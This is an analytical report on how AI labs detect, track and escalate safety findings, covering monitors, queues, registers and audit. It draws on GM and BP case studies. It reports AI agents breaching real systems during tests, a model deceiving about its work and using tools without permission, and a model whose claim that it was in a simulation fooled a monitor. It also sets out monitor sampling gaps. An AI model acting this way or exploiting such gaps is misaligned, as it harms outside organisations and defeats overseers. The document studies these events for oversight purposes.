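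Part of the explanation is probability. Suppose each person has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning any fact she knows. The chance that at least one of the three mentions a fact they all know is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. A fact that only one of them knows has a 40 per cent chance of coming up, and the chance that all three reasons for delay come up is 0.4³, or about 6 per cent. Inviting three more people who know only the shared facts would raise the first figure to 95 per cent and leave the other two unchanged. A larger meeting can therefore feel more thorough even though people mostly repeat facts that everyone there already knows.

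Later experiments found the same problem. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies, covering 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups mentioned far more shared facts than unshared ones (a difference of about two standard deviations). Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. Groups that discussed more of their unshared facts tended to decide better.

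Meeting in person made no difference on average compared with communicating by computer. This fits poorly with Daft and Lengel's ranking, which put face-to-face talk first, but their claim was about working out what an ambiguous problem means, and most of these experiments gave people clear facts to combine.

Many of the participants were students who had just met, and the researchers arranged the facts to mislead them. In ordinary work, the facts that everyone knows often support the right decision. Colleagues also tend to know one another's specialities. In a 1995 experiment, Stasser, Dennis Stewart and Gwen Wittenbaum found that groups used more unshared information when everyone knew who was the expert on what. A lab's biosecurity specialist who is invited to the discussion has this advantage over a student given a random sheet of facts.

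### The switch that nobody owned

General Motors had many cross-team groups, but it took more than nine years to recall cars with a dangerous ignition switch. The switch, used in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other models, turned so easily that a heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This stalled the engine, cut the power steering, and kept the airbags from inflating in a crash. GM recalled about 2.6 million cars in 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

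Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor who investigated for GM's board, reported in May 2014 that engineers had opened an inquiry into the stalling in November 2004 and closed it the following March without a repair. They had decided that the possible fixes took too long, cost too much or did not work well enough. They classified the stalling as a customer convenience problem because they thought a driver could still control a stalled car. They did not realize that the switch also disabled the airbags.

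Other people at GM knew how the airbags worked, so the company as a whole had the information it needed. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper connected the switch with the airbags after investigating a fatal crash. GM had a copy of his report in its files, but the people investigating the airbag failures did not use it for years. This resembles a hidden profile across a whole company.

The problem went through many committees at GM. Witnesses told Valukas that they had raised it and proposed solutions, which then disappeared into one group or another. He struggled to work out who had decided anything, and wrote that "No single person owned any decision". Employees used the term "GM salute" for people crossing their arms and pointing at others to avoid responsibility, and "GM nod" for everyone at a meeting agreeing to a plan that nobody intended to carry out.

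The committees share the blame with Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch. He approved it in 2002 although it did not meet GM's specification, and in 2006 he approved a better one without changing the part number. Investigators later struggled to understand why newer cars had fewer failures, because the switch appeared unchanged in the records. Nobody was responsible for finding out why people were dying in these cars.

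GM assigned an engineer to investigate the airbag failures in 2011, but that did not solve the problem quickly either. Valukas found little urgency in the work that followed. In 2013, an outside expert working for a dead driver's family made the crucial discovery by comparing old and new switches and finding that they differed.

### What a cross-team group needs

For the three working answers, the imaginary lab could make one person responsible for a question such as "Can this model give a novice meaningful help?" This owner must remain responsible until someone with authority answers the question, but needn't be the group's most senior or expert member. The launch manager would be a poor choice, because one of the possible answers would delay her launch. If the finding moves to another group, its new owner should accept it explicitly, so that the previous owner can't just assume someone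 else has it.

The owner also needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if the group misses it. OpenAI's rule for severe alerts sets a 30-minute deadline, with a pause as the default if it is missed. But OpenAI expects "those teams" to pause the activity and doesn't specify who acts if security wants to stop and research does not. A biological finding would need days rather than minutes, but the launch could likewise wait unless the group has resolved the question by the deadline.

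Before the meeting, each member could write down what she knows that the others probably do not. The owner would circulate these notes before anyone recommends release or delay. A general request to discuss everything is unlikely to be enough. In a 1989 experiment, Stasser, Laurie Taylor and Coral Hanna encouraged groups to review the information thoroughly. The groups discussed more of it, but most of the increase was in facts that everyone already knew. Circulating the notes before recommendations matters because Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found in 2010 that people who first learned the others' preferences paid less attention to the information and made worse decisions.

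No experiment has tested an owner, a deadline and this kind of discussion together in an AI lab. People also studied the Columbia and GM cases because they ended badly, so we can't tell from them how often ordinary committees succeed without such rules. But these measures are easier to set up than a matrix or a new department, and a lab could try them on its next few findings.

The group must also be able to reach someone who can decide, and to tell that person where its members disagree. GM had a committee of executives that could order a recall. The committee first considered the switch in December 2013, and the company decided on the recall 45 days later.

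## How much time and spare capacity do findings need?

A cross-team group with an owner and a deadline still needs people with time to do the work. That takes slack, Galbraith's term for spare time, staff and budget. A lab can plan for slack by scheduling more time for tests than it expects to need, holding reviewers and computing power in reserve, and keeping launch dates movable.

One kind of slack can't always replace another. In the imaginary lab, running the red-teamer's prompts another 450 times takes computing power, reading the answers takes a biosecurity specialist, and building a filter takes an engineer. If the only specialist is busy with another model, extra computing power only adds to the answers waiting for her. A movable launch date helps with a shortage of any of these, but customers and salespeople may already be counting on the date.

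### Why a busy team is a slow team

Suppose a review team can handle an average of 10 findings a week and receives an average of 9.5. The team will almost never be idle, but findings will queue because they arrive irregularly, some take much longer to review than others, and the team cannot use a quiet Tuesday to review something that arrives on Thursday. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average time in weeks from a finding's arrival to the end of its review is 1 divided by the difference between weekly capacity and weekly arrivals, or two weeks in this example.

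| Findings arriving per week | Share of time the team is busy | Average time per finding | Chance that a finding takes over a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 weeks | Under 1% |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 weeks | 14% |
| 9 | 90% | 1 week | 37% |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 weeks | 61% |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 weeks | 90% |

In every row, the review itself takes half a working day on average, and the rest of the time is waiting. With 10 or more arrivals a week, the queue tends to grow without limit.

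Small changes in capacity matter a lot when a team is near its limit. With 9.5 arrivals a week, raising weekly capacity from 10 to 11 cuts the average time from two weeks to two-thirds of a week. With 8.5 arrivals, losing one-tenth of the team's capacity triples the average time, from two-thirds of a week to two weeks. Departures can therefore slow reviews considerably until replacements learn the job. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, from April 2025, lists several departures from OpenAI within a year, including those of its alignment lead John Schulman and its safety lead Lilian Weng.

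The formula assumes that findings arrive at random around a steady average, that most reviews are short and a few are very long (an exponential distribution), and that the team takes one finding at a time in order of arrival. It also assumes that nobody abandons a finding and that the queue has had time to settle. Real labs will differ from these assumptions. If every review took the same time, the average time at 9.5 arrivals would fall to just over one week. A team that starts with an empty queue and is busy for only a month would also have shorter delays than the table shows. But findings probably come in bursts as launches approach, which makes delays longer.

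A lab could also sort its findings by urgency instead of hiring more reviewers. If one finding a week is urgent and the team always stops other work to handle it, urgent findings take just over half a working day on average, however long the others wait. This requires much less spare capacity than keeping a large reserve, but somebody has to recognize the urgent finding when it arrives. The OpenAI responders who advised against stopping a test on 27 June would probably not have marked that alert as urgent.

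A fixed launch date may prevent long queues because reviewers shorten their work to finish on time. Managers then see every finding closed by the deadline but cannot easily tell what the reviewers skipped.

### From six months to a few days

The best-known example of compressed testing is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. In July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week, and an employee said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that safety staff had nine days for testing, worked 20-hour days and lacked time to double-check their results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

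According to the Journal, a later analysis found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion. OpenAI's system card, published that August, rated the risk from persuasion "medium", which the company's rules allowed. Outsiders can't tell from these conflicting accounts whether the rushed tests missed a real problem, but staff would want time to check this kind of result.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its newest models from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers of o3, a later model, had less than a week. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

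That reply is partly convincing, because a computer can run thousands of prompts overnight, so a shorter window does not always mean less testing. But automation helps less in finding problems nobody has thought of. And a study of whether novices can follow a model's instructions in a laboratory takes weeks, however fast the model answers.

Time was also short at Anthropic in early 2026. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 records that the outside evaluator Apollo Research received an early version on 24 January, 12 days before the release. Apollo found no new examples of severe misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and it gave no formal assessment. The card also discloses that Anthropic staff, under time pressure, had used the model to debug the infrastructure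 for the model's own evaluations, and it acknowledges the risk that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it.

These scattered accounts suggest that short testing windows are not limited to one company. They are not enough to establish that windows have kept shrinking since 2025, and system cards seldom give each test's start and end dates.

### A launch that moved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the company had been aiming for an October launch when researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She also said it was more likely to push ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes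 by using outside tools that might be unsafe.

A lab could still move a launch date that was only days or weeks away. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI held back its latest model the day before its annual developer conference. Beaumont called the decision a delay, but Zeff reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would work on the safety of future models instead.

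Neither account gives the length of the tests, so the case is better evidence that the release date could be moved than that the testers had plenty of time. The date may also have been unusually easy to move, because OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorization, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly supporting a slowdown. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) had reported two weeks earlier that he thought safety, rather than business pressure, must determine the company's speed. Zeff described it as rare for a major developer to drop a release for safety reasons.

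### Robinson's case for slow planning

The delay did not satisfy David Robinson, who left OpenAI within days. He had led transparency work on the safety team and, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), had led the safety reports for a dozen launches. He explained his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October.

Robinson argued that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, which the company calls iterative deployment. It looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as systems become more capable. One of his examples was OpenAI's failure to contain its agents during testing.

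He called his colleagues smart and hard-working but said the company was failing to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He also told Business Insider that work from every department at OpenAI came together at once, in a process full of adrenaline. In the queue model, a team most needs spare capacity during a burst like this.

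Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants. Engadget's Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quotes him on "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", which are meant to keep an occasional, unavoidable human mistake from causing a disaster. A second reviewer may catch the first one's mistake, but only if she has time to look at the evidence herself instead of approving the summary.

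An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was securing its research and testing environments, training models to complete tasks responsibly, working more with outside evaluators and improving live monitoring. The spokesperson also said OpenAI was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures address some of Robinson's concerns about the breach. But better monitoring and more outside evaluation will also produce more findings, and the spokesperson did not promise more time or people to review them.

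OpenAI seems to devote substantial resources to safety. 卜's *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”* reports that its president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview before the launch of Astra that a lot of computing power had gone into safety and alignment, and that both were becoming bottlenecks in development. A lab with a large safety budget can still lack spare capacity if the work grows as fast as the budget.

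### What a company can learn by releasing

A serious argument for iterative deployment is that users try things testers never imagined, and releasing models in small steps lets a company discover problems while the harm is still limited. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and began withdrawing it three days later.

The comparison with nuclear power also has limits. Nuclear engineers can plan carefully because they understand reactor physics and have decades of experience with how plants fail. AI developers know much less about their models, so a lab that spent two years planning might prepare for the wrong dangers.

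But learning from failures is acceptable only if the failures are small, visible and reversible. A company can withdraw a chatbot that flatters users, but it can't take back pathogen instructions that somebody has already copied. Gradual release would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because it happened during a test. Learning also takes spare capacity, because somebody has to study what happened at one stage before the company begins the next, and a team already preparing another launch may not have time.

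### Can there be too much slack?

Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati found in *Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?* (1996) that departments with a moderate amount of slack, or spare time and budget, produced more valuable innovations than those with too little or too much. They surveyed 264 departments in two multinational companies, measuring slack by asking how badly output would suffer if a tenth of the staff's time or the department's budget went to something else. They proposed that slack allows people to experiment but weakens the discipline that ends bad projects.

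A safety team with no deadline might similarly spend months on an interesting but harmless quirk while the three working answers wait. But the best amount of slack for innovation is a poor guide to the best amount for safety. A lab should accept more idle time in safety work because missing a serious finding may allow irreversible harm, while a department that misses a good idea loses some profit. The study was also a survey, so it is hard to know whether slack caused the differences in innovation.

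Hospitals offer a closer comparison because overload there can kill patients. Ludwig Kuntz, Roman Mennicken and Stefan Scholtes examined the records of 82,280 seriously ill patients at 83 German hospitals in *Stress on the Ward* (2015). They estimated that deaths rose sharply once occupancy passed 92.5 per cent. Among patients exposed to occupancy above that level in their first week, they attributed one death in seven to it. They suggested that hospitals cope with rising demand until they run out of spare capacity, after which staff make more mistakes and have to ration care.

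An AI lab should not adopt 92.5 per cent as its own limit, because the hospital study was observational and dealt with patients rather than safety findings. But the study supports the queue model's prediction that a department can appear to cope well until it is nearly full, and it suggests that the quality of the work may suffer as well as its speed.

Slack also does little for a finding that people misunderstand, as OpenAI's responders may have done with the June alert.

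### Who pays for waiting

A lab that waits bears most of the cost itself, in lost sales and perhaps lost customers, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a four-week delay would cost a company $400 million, and a serious accident would cost the company $5 billion and everyone else $45 billion. If the company counts only its own losses, it should wait when the delay reduces the chance of an accident by more than 8 percentage points. If it counts everyone's losses, that threshold falls to 0.8 points. A reduction between the two thresholds makes waiting worthwhile for society as a whole but not for the company.

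These figures are invented, and a company may care about more than its own losses. But the gap explains why executives who want more time might still hesitate to take it alone. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first meet conditions that include publicly acknowledging the change. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the leading companies to slow down together, and Altman has backed the idea. A shared minimum test period would reduce the disadvantage of waiting if companies could check one another's compliance.

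Companies may also overestimate how much they lose by keeping slack, because they compare it with a launch that goes smoothly. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had to shut down work on a whole family of models, which caused idle time it had not planned.

### Keeping the time from disappearing

Spare time built into a schedule is easily used for something else. Before the Columbia accident, NASA managers received a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a space-station launch due in February 2004. The accident investigators concluded that schedule pressure had made managers more willing to accept substandard performance. A lab that schedules testing by counting back from an announced launch date runs a similar risk, because if training finishes two weeks late, shortening the tests is the easiest way to recover the time.

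The imaginary lab could instead guarantee its testers at least 20 working days, starting when they receive the version it intends to release. The launch date would then depend on when training ends. Twenty days is only an example. A lab should base the minimum on how long its slowest important test takes, plus some time to investigate surprising results.

The whole testing period should restart after further training, but a change to a filter should require repeating only the relevant tests. In the Financial Times report, former OpenAI employees criticized the practice of testing an earlier version than the one the company released. OpenAI said the versions were basically identical, but small changes in training can alter behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. Filter changes need a lighter rule because if repairing a filter added another 20 days, the launch manager would have a reason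 to leave it alone. Somebody other than the launch manager should decide which rule applies, though that person may not be able to delay the launch.

Reserve reviewers can do other work while they wait, such as comparing summaries with transcripts or repeating old tests, as long as they can drop it when an urgent finding arrives. They should already know the models and tools, because training a reviewer during an emergency takes time from the people handling it.

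Computing power needs similar protection. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. When Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute", according to Lawfare. A reserve is more dependable if the safety team controls it and other teams have to ask before borrowing from it.

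## What can monitoring, tracking and reporting systems do?

Even reviewers with time to spare can only work on the findings that reach them. Findings reach them through what Galbraith called vertical information systems. An AI lab needs several of these systems, and it can be good at one and bad at another.

A detection system is usually a monitor, a program (often an AI model itself) that checks what another model does or writes and flags anything that looks dangerous. A tracking system, or register, keeps a record of each finding until somebody resolves it. A decision document, such as a system card or a safety case, presents the evidence about a model in a form executives can act on. At OpenAI in May 2026, somebody detected the agents' message board, but apparently nobody tracked the finding.

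### Monitors that page people

Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning mainly when employees used coding agents. It has since extended this monitoring to the training and evaluation of its frontier models. The monitoring also covers the models' actions, and OpenAI wants to extend it to all work in which a model can use tools.

When a monitor finds something concerning, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and whoever answers may end the experiment. Under the rule already described, staff then have another 30 minutes before they should pause the activity. Even if OpenAI meets both targets, an agent could keep going for an hour after the monitor finds the problem. An hour may be too long. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude published a malicious software package that was online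 for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it pages do not respond within a short time. This would help if everyone was asleep, but not if somebody answered and wrongly decided that the run could continue, as happened on 27 June. Another planned tool would let responders find and stop all evaluations of a given type, or all those using a given agent. It might have helped OpenAI find the version of the dangerous model that it overlooked in its July shutdown.

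Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier to detect models that aggressively probe their test environment or unexpectedly reach the internet. It blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a human. A false alarm ends a test run that staff can usually repeat. Anthropic uses a modified version in training because a model might otherwise learn to evade the classifier.

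### Testing a monitor on a known case

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have given more than a day's warning of the breach. The estimate is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the monitoring will catch the next incident. OpenAI expanded the system after the breach, when it already knew what the monitors needed to catch. It also gave no false alarm rate with the estimate, and a monitor that flagged every run would have passed the same test. One success is also little evidence of reliability, since even a monitor that catches only 20 per cent of such incidents could have caught this one.

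A more convincing test would use incidents that the monitor's builders had never seen, mixed with many harmless runs. Even if the monitor passed, an alert would only help if the person who received it made a good decision.

### How Anthropic found its own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure of the breach on 21 July prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company stopped all such tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next. In 141,006 test runs, it found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed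 the intrusions.

The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 77 years of full-time work.

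In a letter, the office of US Rep. Casar objected that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This is a fair criticism. Anthropic acknowledged that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. But it had kept the transcripts, so it could search them once it knew what to look for.

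Anthropic also tested its existing monitors on three of the incidents. Its offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards, while "auto mode", a feature of its coding product, checks each action before it happens.

| Model in the incident | Offline monitor | Share of actions that auto mode would have denied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Would probably have missed it, flagging about 1% of actions | 66% |
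| Claude Opus 4.7 | Would have caught it, flagging about half of the actions in the attack | 55% |
| Internal research model | Would have caught it, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused | 7% |

Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this claim. When Anthropic hid the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only actions and results, it flagged about half of the cases. But hiding the reasoning would have made the internal model's incident harder to catch, so it would be sensible to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning. These tests also used known cases, but they are more informative than OpenAI's estimate because Anthropic published the failures.

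### What a monitor never reads

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, lists how much of Anthropic's internal traffic its offline monitors read. They read a quarter of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic involving tools. According to the blog, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened where the rate was 0.2 per cent.

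If a monitor reads a random 0.2 per cent of requests, it has one chance in 500 of seeing a harmful act that takes a single request. If an attack takes 100 requests, the chance that the monitor reads at least one is 18 per cent (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰), and with 1,000 requests it is 86 per cent. Sampling can work fairly well against long attacks if the monitor recognizes an attack from a fragment, but it is almost useless against short ones.

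The monitors did not cover some activity. In one case the blog describes, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a record. Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

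### Nine serious runs among a thousand alerts

When a lab monitors every run, even a monitor that seems accurate can produce far more false alerts than true ones, because serious runs are rare. Suppose 10 of 100,000 runs are serious. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of serious runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones will produce 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real.

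| Design | Serious runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Share of alerts that are serious | Reading time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, as above | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 252 hours |
| A stricter monitor that catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.1% | 7 | 100 | 6.5% | 27 hours |
| The original monitor, then a second check that keeps 90% of true alerts and 5% of false ones | 8.1 | 50 | 14% | 15 hours |

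The second check saves almost all of the reading but misses about one more serious run. This estimate assumes the two stages make independent mistakes. If the same reasoning misleads both, the second check may discard exactly the runs that matter. Anthropic uses a similar two-stage system, which sends researchers about 50 cases a week.

People who review alerts also get used to false ones. With the first monitor, a reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99 per cent of the time. Something like this may have happened at Anthropic, where automated monitors flagged flawed training environments and human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives. The environments stayed in use longer than they should have, and Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

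A lab should require a reason for dismissing an alert and have a second person reread some of the dismissed ones. It can save time by grouping alerts with the same cause, since one broken test may account for hundreds. It should rank alerts by possible harm as well as probability. An alert that an agent may have reached the internet deserves immediate attention even if nine in ten such alerts are false.

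*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar argument about reports to governments. Overly broad definitions of what to report produce so many reports that the important ones are hard to find, and a government that can receive reports may still lack the capacity to act on them.

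### One finding in a register

Once a reviewer decides that an alert is real, or a red-teamer finds something herself, the finding needs to be recorded in a register where it will stay visible. The labs publish much less about their registers than about their monitors, so this example is imaginary. It shows the entry on 3 March for the three working answers the red-teamer got the day before.

| Field | Entry |
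|---|---|
| Observation, in the finder's words | Three of 50 attempts gave what looks like working help (restricted link to all 50 transcripts) |
| Model version and safeguards | Test version 14, no output filter |
| Severity, and who set it | High for now, set by the head of evaluations |
| Uncertainty | True rate between 1% and 17%; no specialist has read the answers |
| Disagreement about meaning | Whether help that a textbook also offers should count |
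| Related entries | None found |
| Owner | Biosecurity specialist, who accepted on 3 March |
| Next step and deadline | Judge the three answers by 6 March |
| If the deadline passes | The launch waits, and the head of safety receives an alert |
| Outcome, decider and reasons | Open |

On 6 March the specialist records that two of the three answers would work. She adds this below the red-teamer's observation so that later readers can see both. She remains the owner until the safeguards engineer accepts ownership. The engineer builds a filter, and the red-teamer makes 450 attempts against the version that the company intends to release. Two succeed, which suggests a true success rate between 0.05 and 1.6 per cent.

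The engineer cannot close the entry, because somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough. On 20 March the decision maker accepts it and writes down why. The register records the outcome as "risk accepted", separate from "fixed" and "false alarm". Six weeks later a customer reports a prompt that gets past the filter. The employee who receives the report finds the old entry and reopens it instead of starting from scratch.

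Several of these fields address failures described earlier. General Motors' investigators lost years partly because a redesigned switch kept its old part number, so the register records exactly which model the tester used. One of NASA's databases left out foam strikes that had been given the less serious label, so minor findings belong in the same register as major ones. At OpenAI, a search on 27 June might have found the May sighting if the first team had logged it in words the responders would think to search for.

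A register also creates work, and busy testers will log fewer findings if each entry takes an hour. The finder should therefore have to fill in only the first two fields. Managers may also start to care more about closing entries than solving problems, particularly if the number of open entries affects their bonuses.

### Documents for decision makers

A register lists individual findings, but a decision maker also needs to know what the findings show as a whole. System cards, risk reports and safety cases can all help with this, but the terms are not interchangeable. Anthropic called a 2025 pilot document a risk report because the company was not arguing that it had achieved a level of risk set in advance.

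*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, recommends that companies write a risk report whenever they deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report should set out the argument that the model is safe to deploy. The paper notes that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its public announcement. Linking the report to internal deployment would give decision makers the evidence while they could still use it.

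A decision document can also omit a danger because its writers never thought of it. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 outside contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models used them without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic now says it did not consider the platforms these contractors used as a source of risk in its February 2026 report, and it has changed the report's rating from "very low" to "low". An outside reviewer might not have noticed the omission. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report.

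### The refinery with a low injury rate

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City pumped too much flammable liquid into a tower. The liquid overflowed and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found in its 2007 report that shortly before the explosion, a gauge showed the liquid in the tower at about 8 feet and falling, when the real level was about 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm had failed to sound.

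BP's managers also relied on a misleading measure. They judged safety largely by the rate of injuries to workers, which in 2004 was the lowest in the refinery's history. That rate mostly reflects common accidents, such as falls. It reveals little about process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. Process safety depends on things like working alarms and sound pipes. A panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker concluded in January 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable. But about two months before the explosion, consultants who surveyed the refinery's workers had reported that many feared for their lives.

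The nearest AI equivalent may be the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests in standard tests. A lab can measure this rate easily and improve it steadily, but can learn little from it about whether an agent might break out of a test or whether anyone would notice. A count of recorded incidents can be more misleading. At Anthropic, the setting that turned off the contractors' biology classifiers also turned off the logging of their flags, so anyone who checked the number of flags during those eleven months would have seen nothing alarming. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse, but it could not have known this at the time.

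After the Texas City refinery explosion, the American Petroleum Institute developed process safety indicators that cover near misses and failures of routine maintenance as well as serious accidents. An AI lab could similarly report the share of agent activity that its monitors cover, the hours for which any safeguard was off, the number of overdue findings, and how often a model crossed a boundary without doing harm. A fault that disables a safeguard may also stop the lab from measuring coverage correctly, so somebody should check the coverage figures independently, for instance by sending a test request that ought to trigger a flag.

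### Numbers, meetings and AI summaries

Even good indicators need interpretation. If the number of near misses doubles, the models may be getting worse, or employees may be reporting more. Daft and Lengel's ranking implies that a dashboard is poorly suited to resolving this kind of ambiguity. It suits facts that people already understand, such as how many findings are overdue. In May 2026, a dashboard might have shown "unauthorized messages between agents: 1", which looks trivial. In the imaginary register, an entry under "disagreement about meaning" should put the finding on a meeting agenda, even if the count is small.

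Leaders could also ask an AI model to read and summarize the findings. A model can read all fifty transcripts, or a thousand alerts, without tiring. It can compare a new finding with every old one, and might have connected the June alert with the May sighting if both had been in a register. Some of this is already happening. Besides the search that Claude carried out, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk.

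But models also leave out qualifications. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared thousands of AI summaries of scientific papers with the originals. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the papers did, even when asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the odds of an overly broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries written by people. Newer models may do better, but a lab should not assume that a reminder will work as well on a model as it did on the people in the experiments by Graeber and colleagues.

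A summarizing model may also accept the claims of the model it is summarizing, as Anthropic's monitor accepted those of Mythos 5. People can make this mistake too. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, partly because Claude had written that the systems it attacked were simulated. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said. If a company uses a single model for all its summaries, the same error could appear in every report that reaches its leaders, including reports that came by separate routes.

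The summaries can also discourage people from looking further. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, observes that people who give AI long tasks increasingly check scores and model-written summaries instead of the work itself. In one case it describes, the dashboard was green and nobody opened the notebook behind it for three days. A lab could require each claim in a summary to link to the passage that supports it, and ask a different model to look for what the summary left out. For the most serious findings, someone who knows the subject should still read the originals before the decision maker reads the summary.

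## Do boards, internal auditors and outside evaluators learn what managers do not pass on?

Even when a monitor pages the right people and a register holds a perfect entry, the launch manager may decide that the board needn't hear about three working answers. In the earlier calculation, adding a route that bypassed her raised the share of warnings delivered from 20 to 53 per cent.

Directors need not depend on the red-teamer to tell them about a finding that managers did not pass on. She may log it, see that somebody has closed it, and assume that somebody senior agreed. An auditor or outside evaluator can look for it by reading the register of findings, questioning staff and comparing their answers with what the directors received.

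### The three lines

The widely used three-lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors revised in 2020, divides responsibility for risk among three groups. The people who make and sell the product manage its risks from day to day. Risk oversight teams, including compliance and risk departments, give them expert help, monitor their work and challenge it. Internal audit checks whether both groups are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

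In the imaginary lab, the launch manager and the safeguards engineer work in operations, and the keeper of the safety framework works in risk oversight. All three ultimately answer to the chief executive. The head of internal audit should answer to the board, which approves her appointment and can dismiss her. She would check whether the specialist's judgement reached the person who decided whether the model was safe, but would not make that decision herself.

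Many banks used the "three lines of defense" model before the financial crisis of 2008. A British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security", because responsibilities were blurred and auditors and risk staff lacked the status to challenge the people making the money. A lab that copied only the organization chart could develop the same false sense of security.

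### An internal auditor for an AI lab

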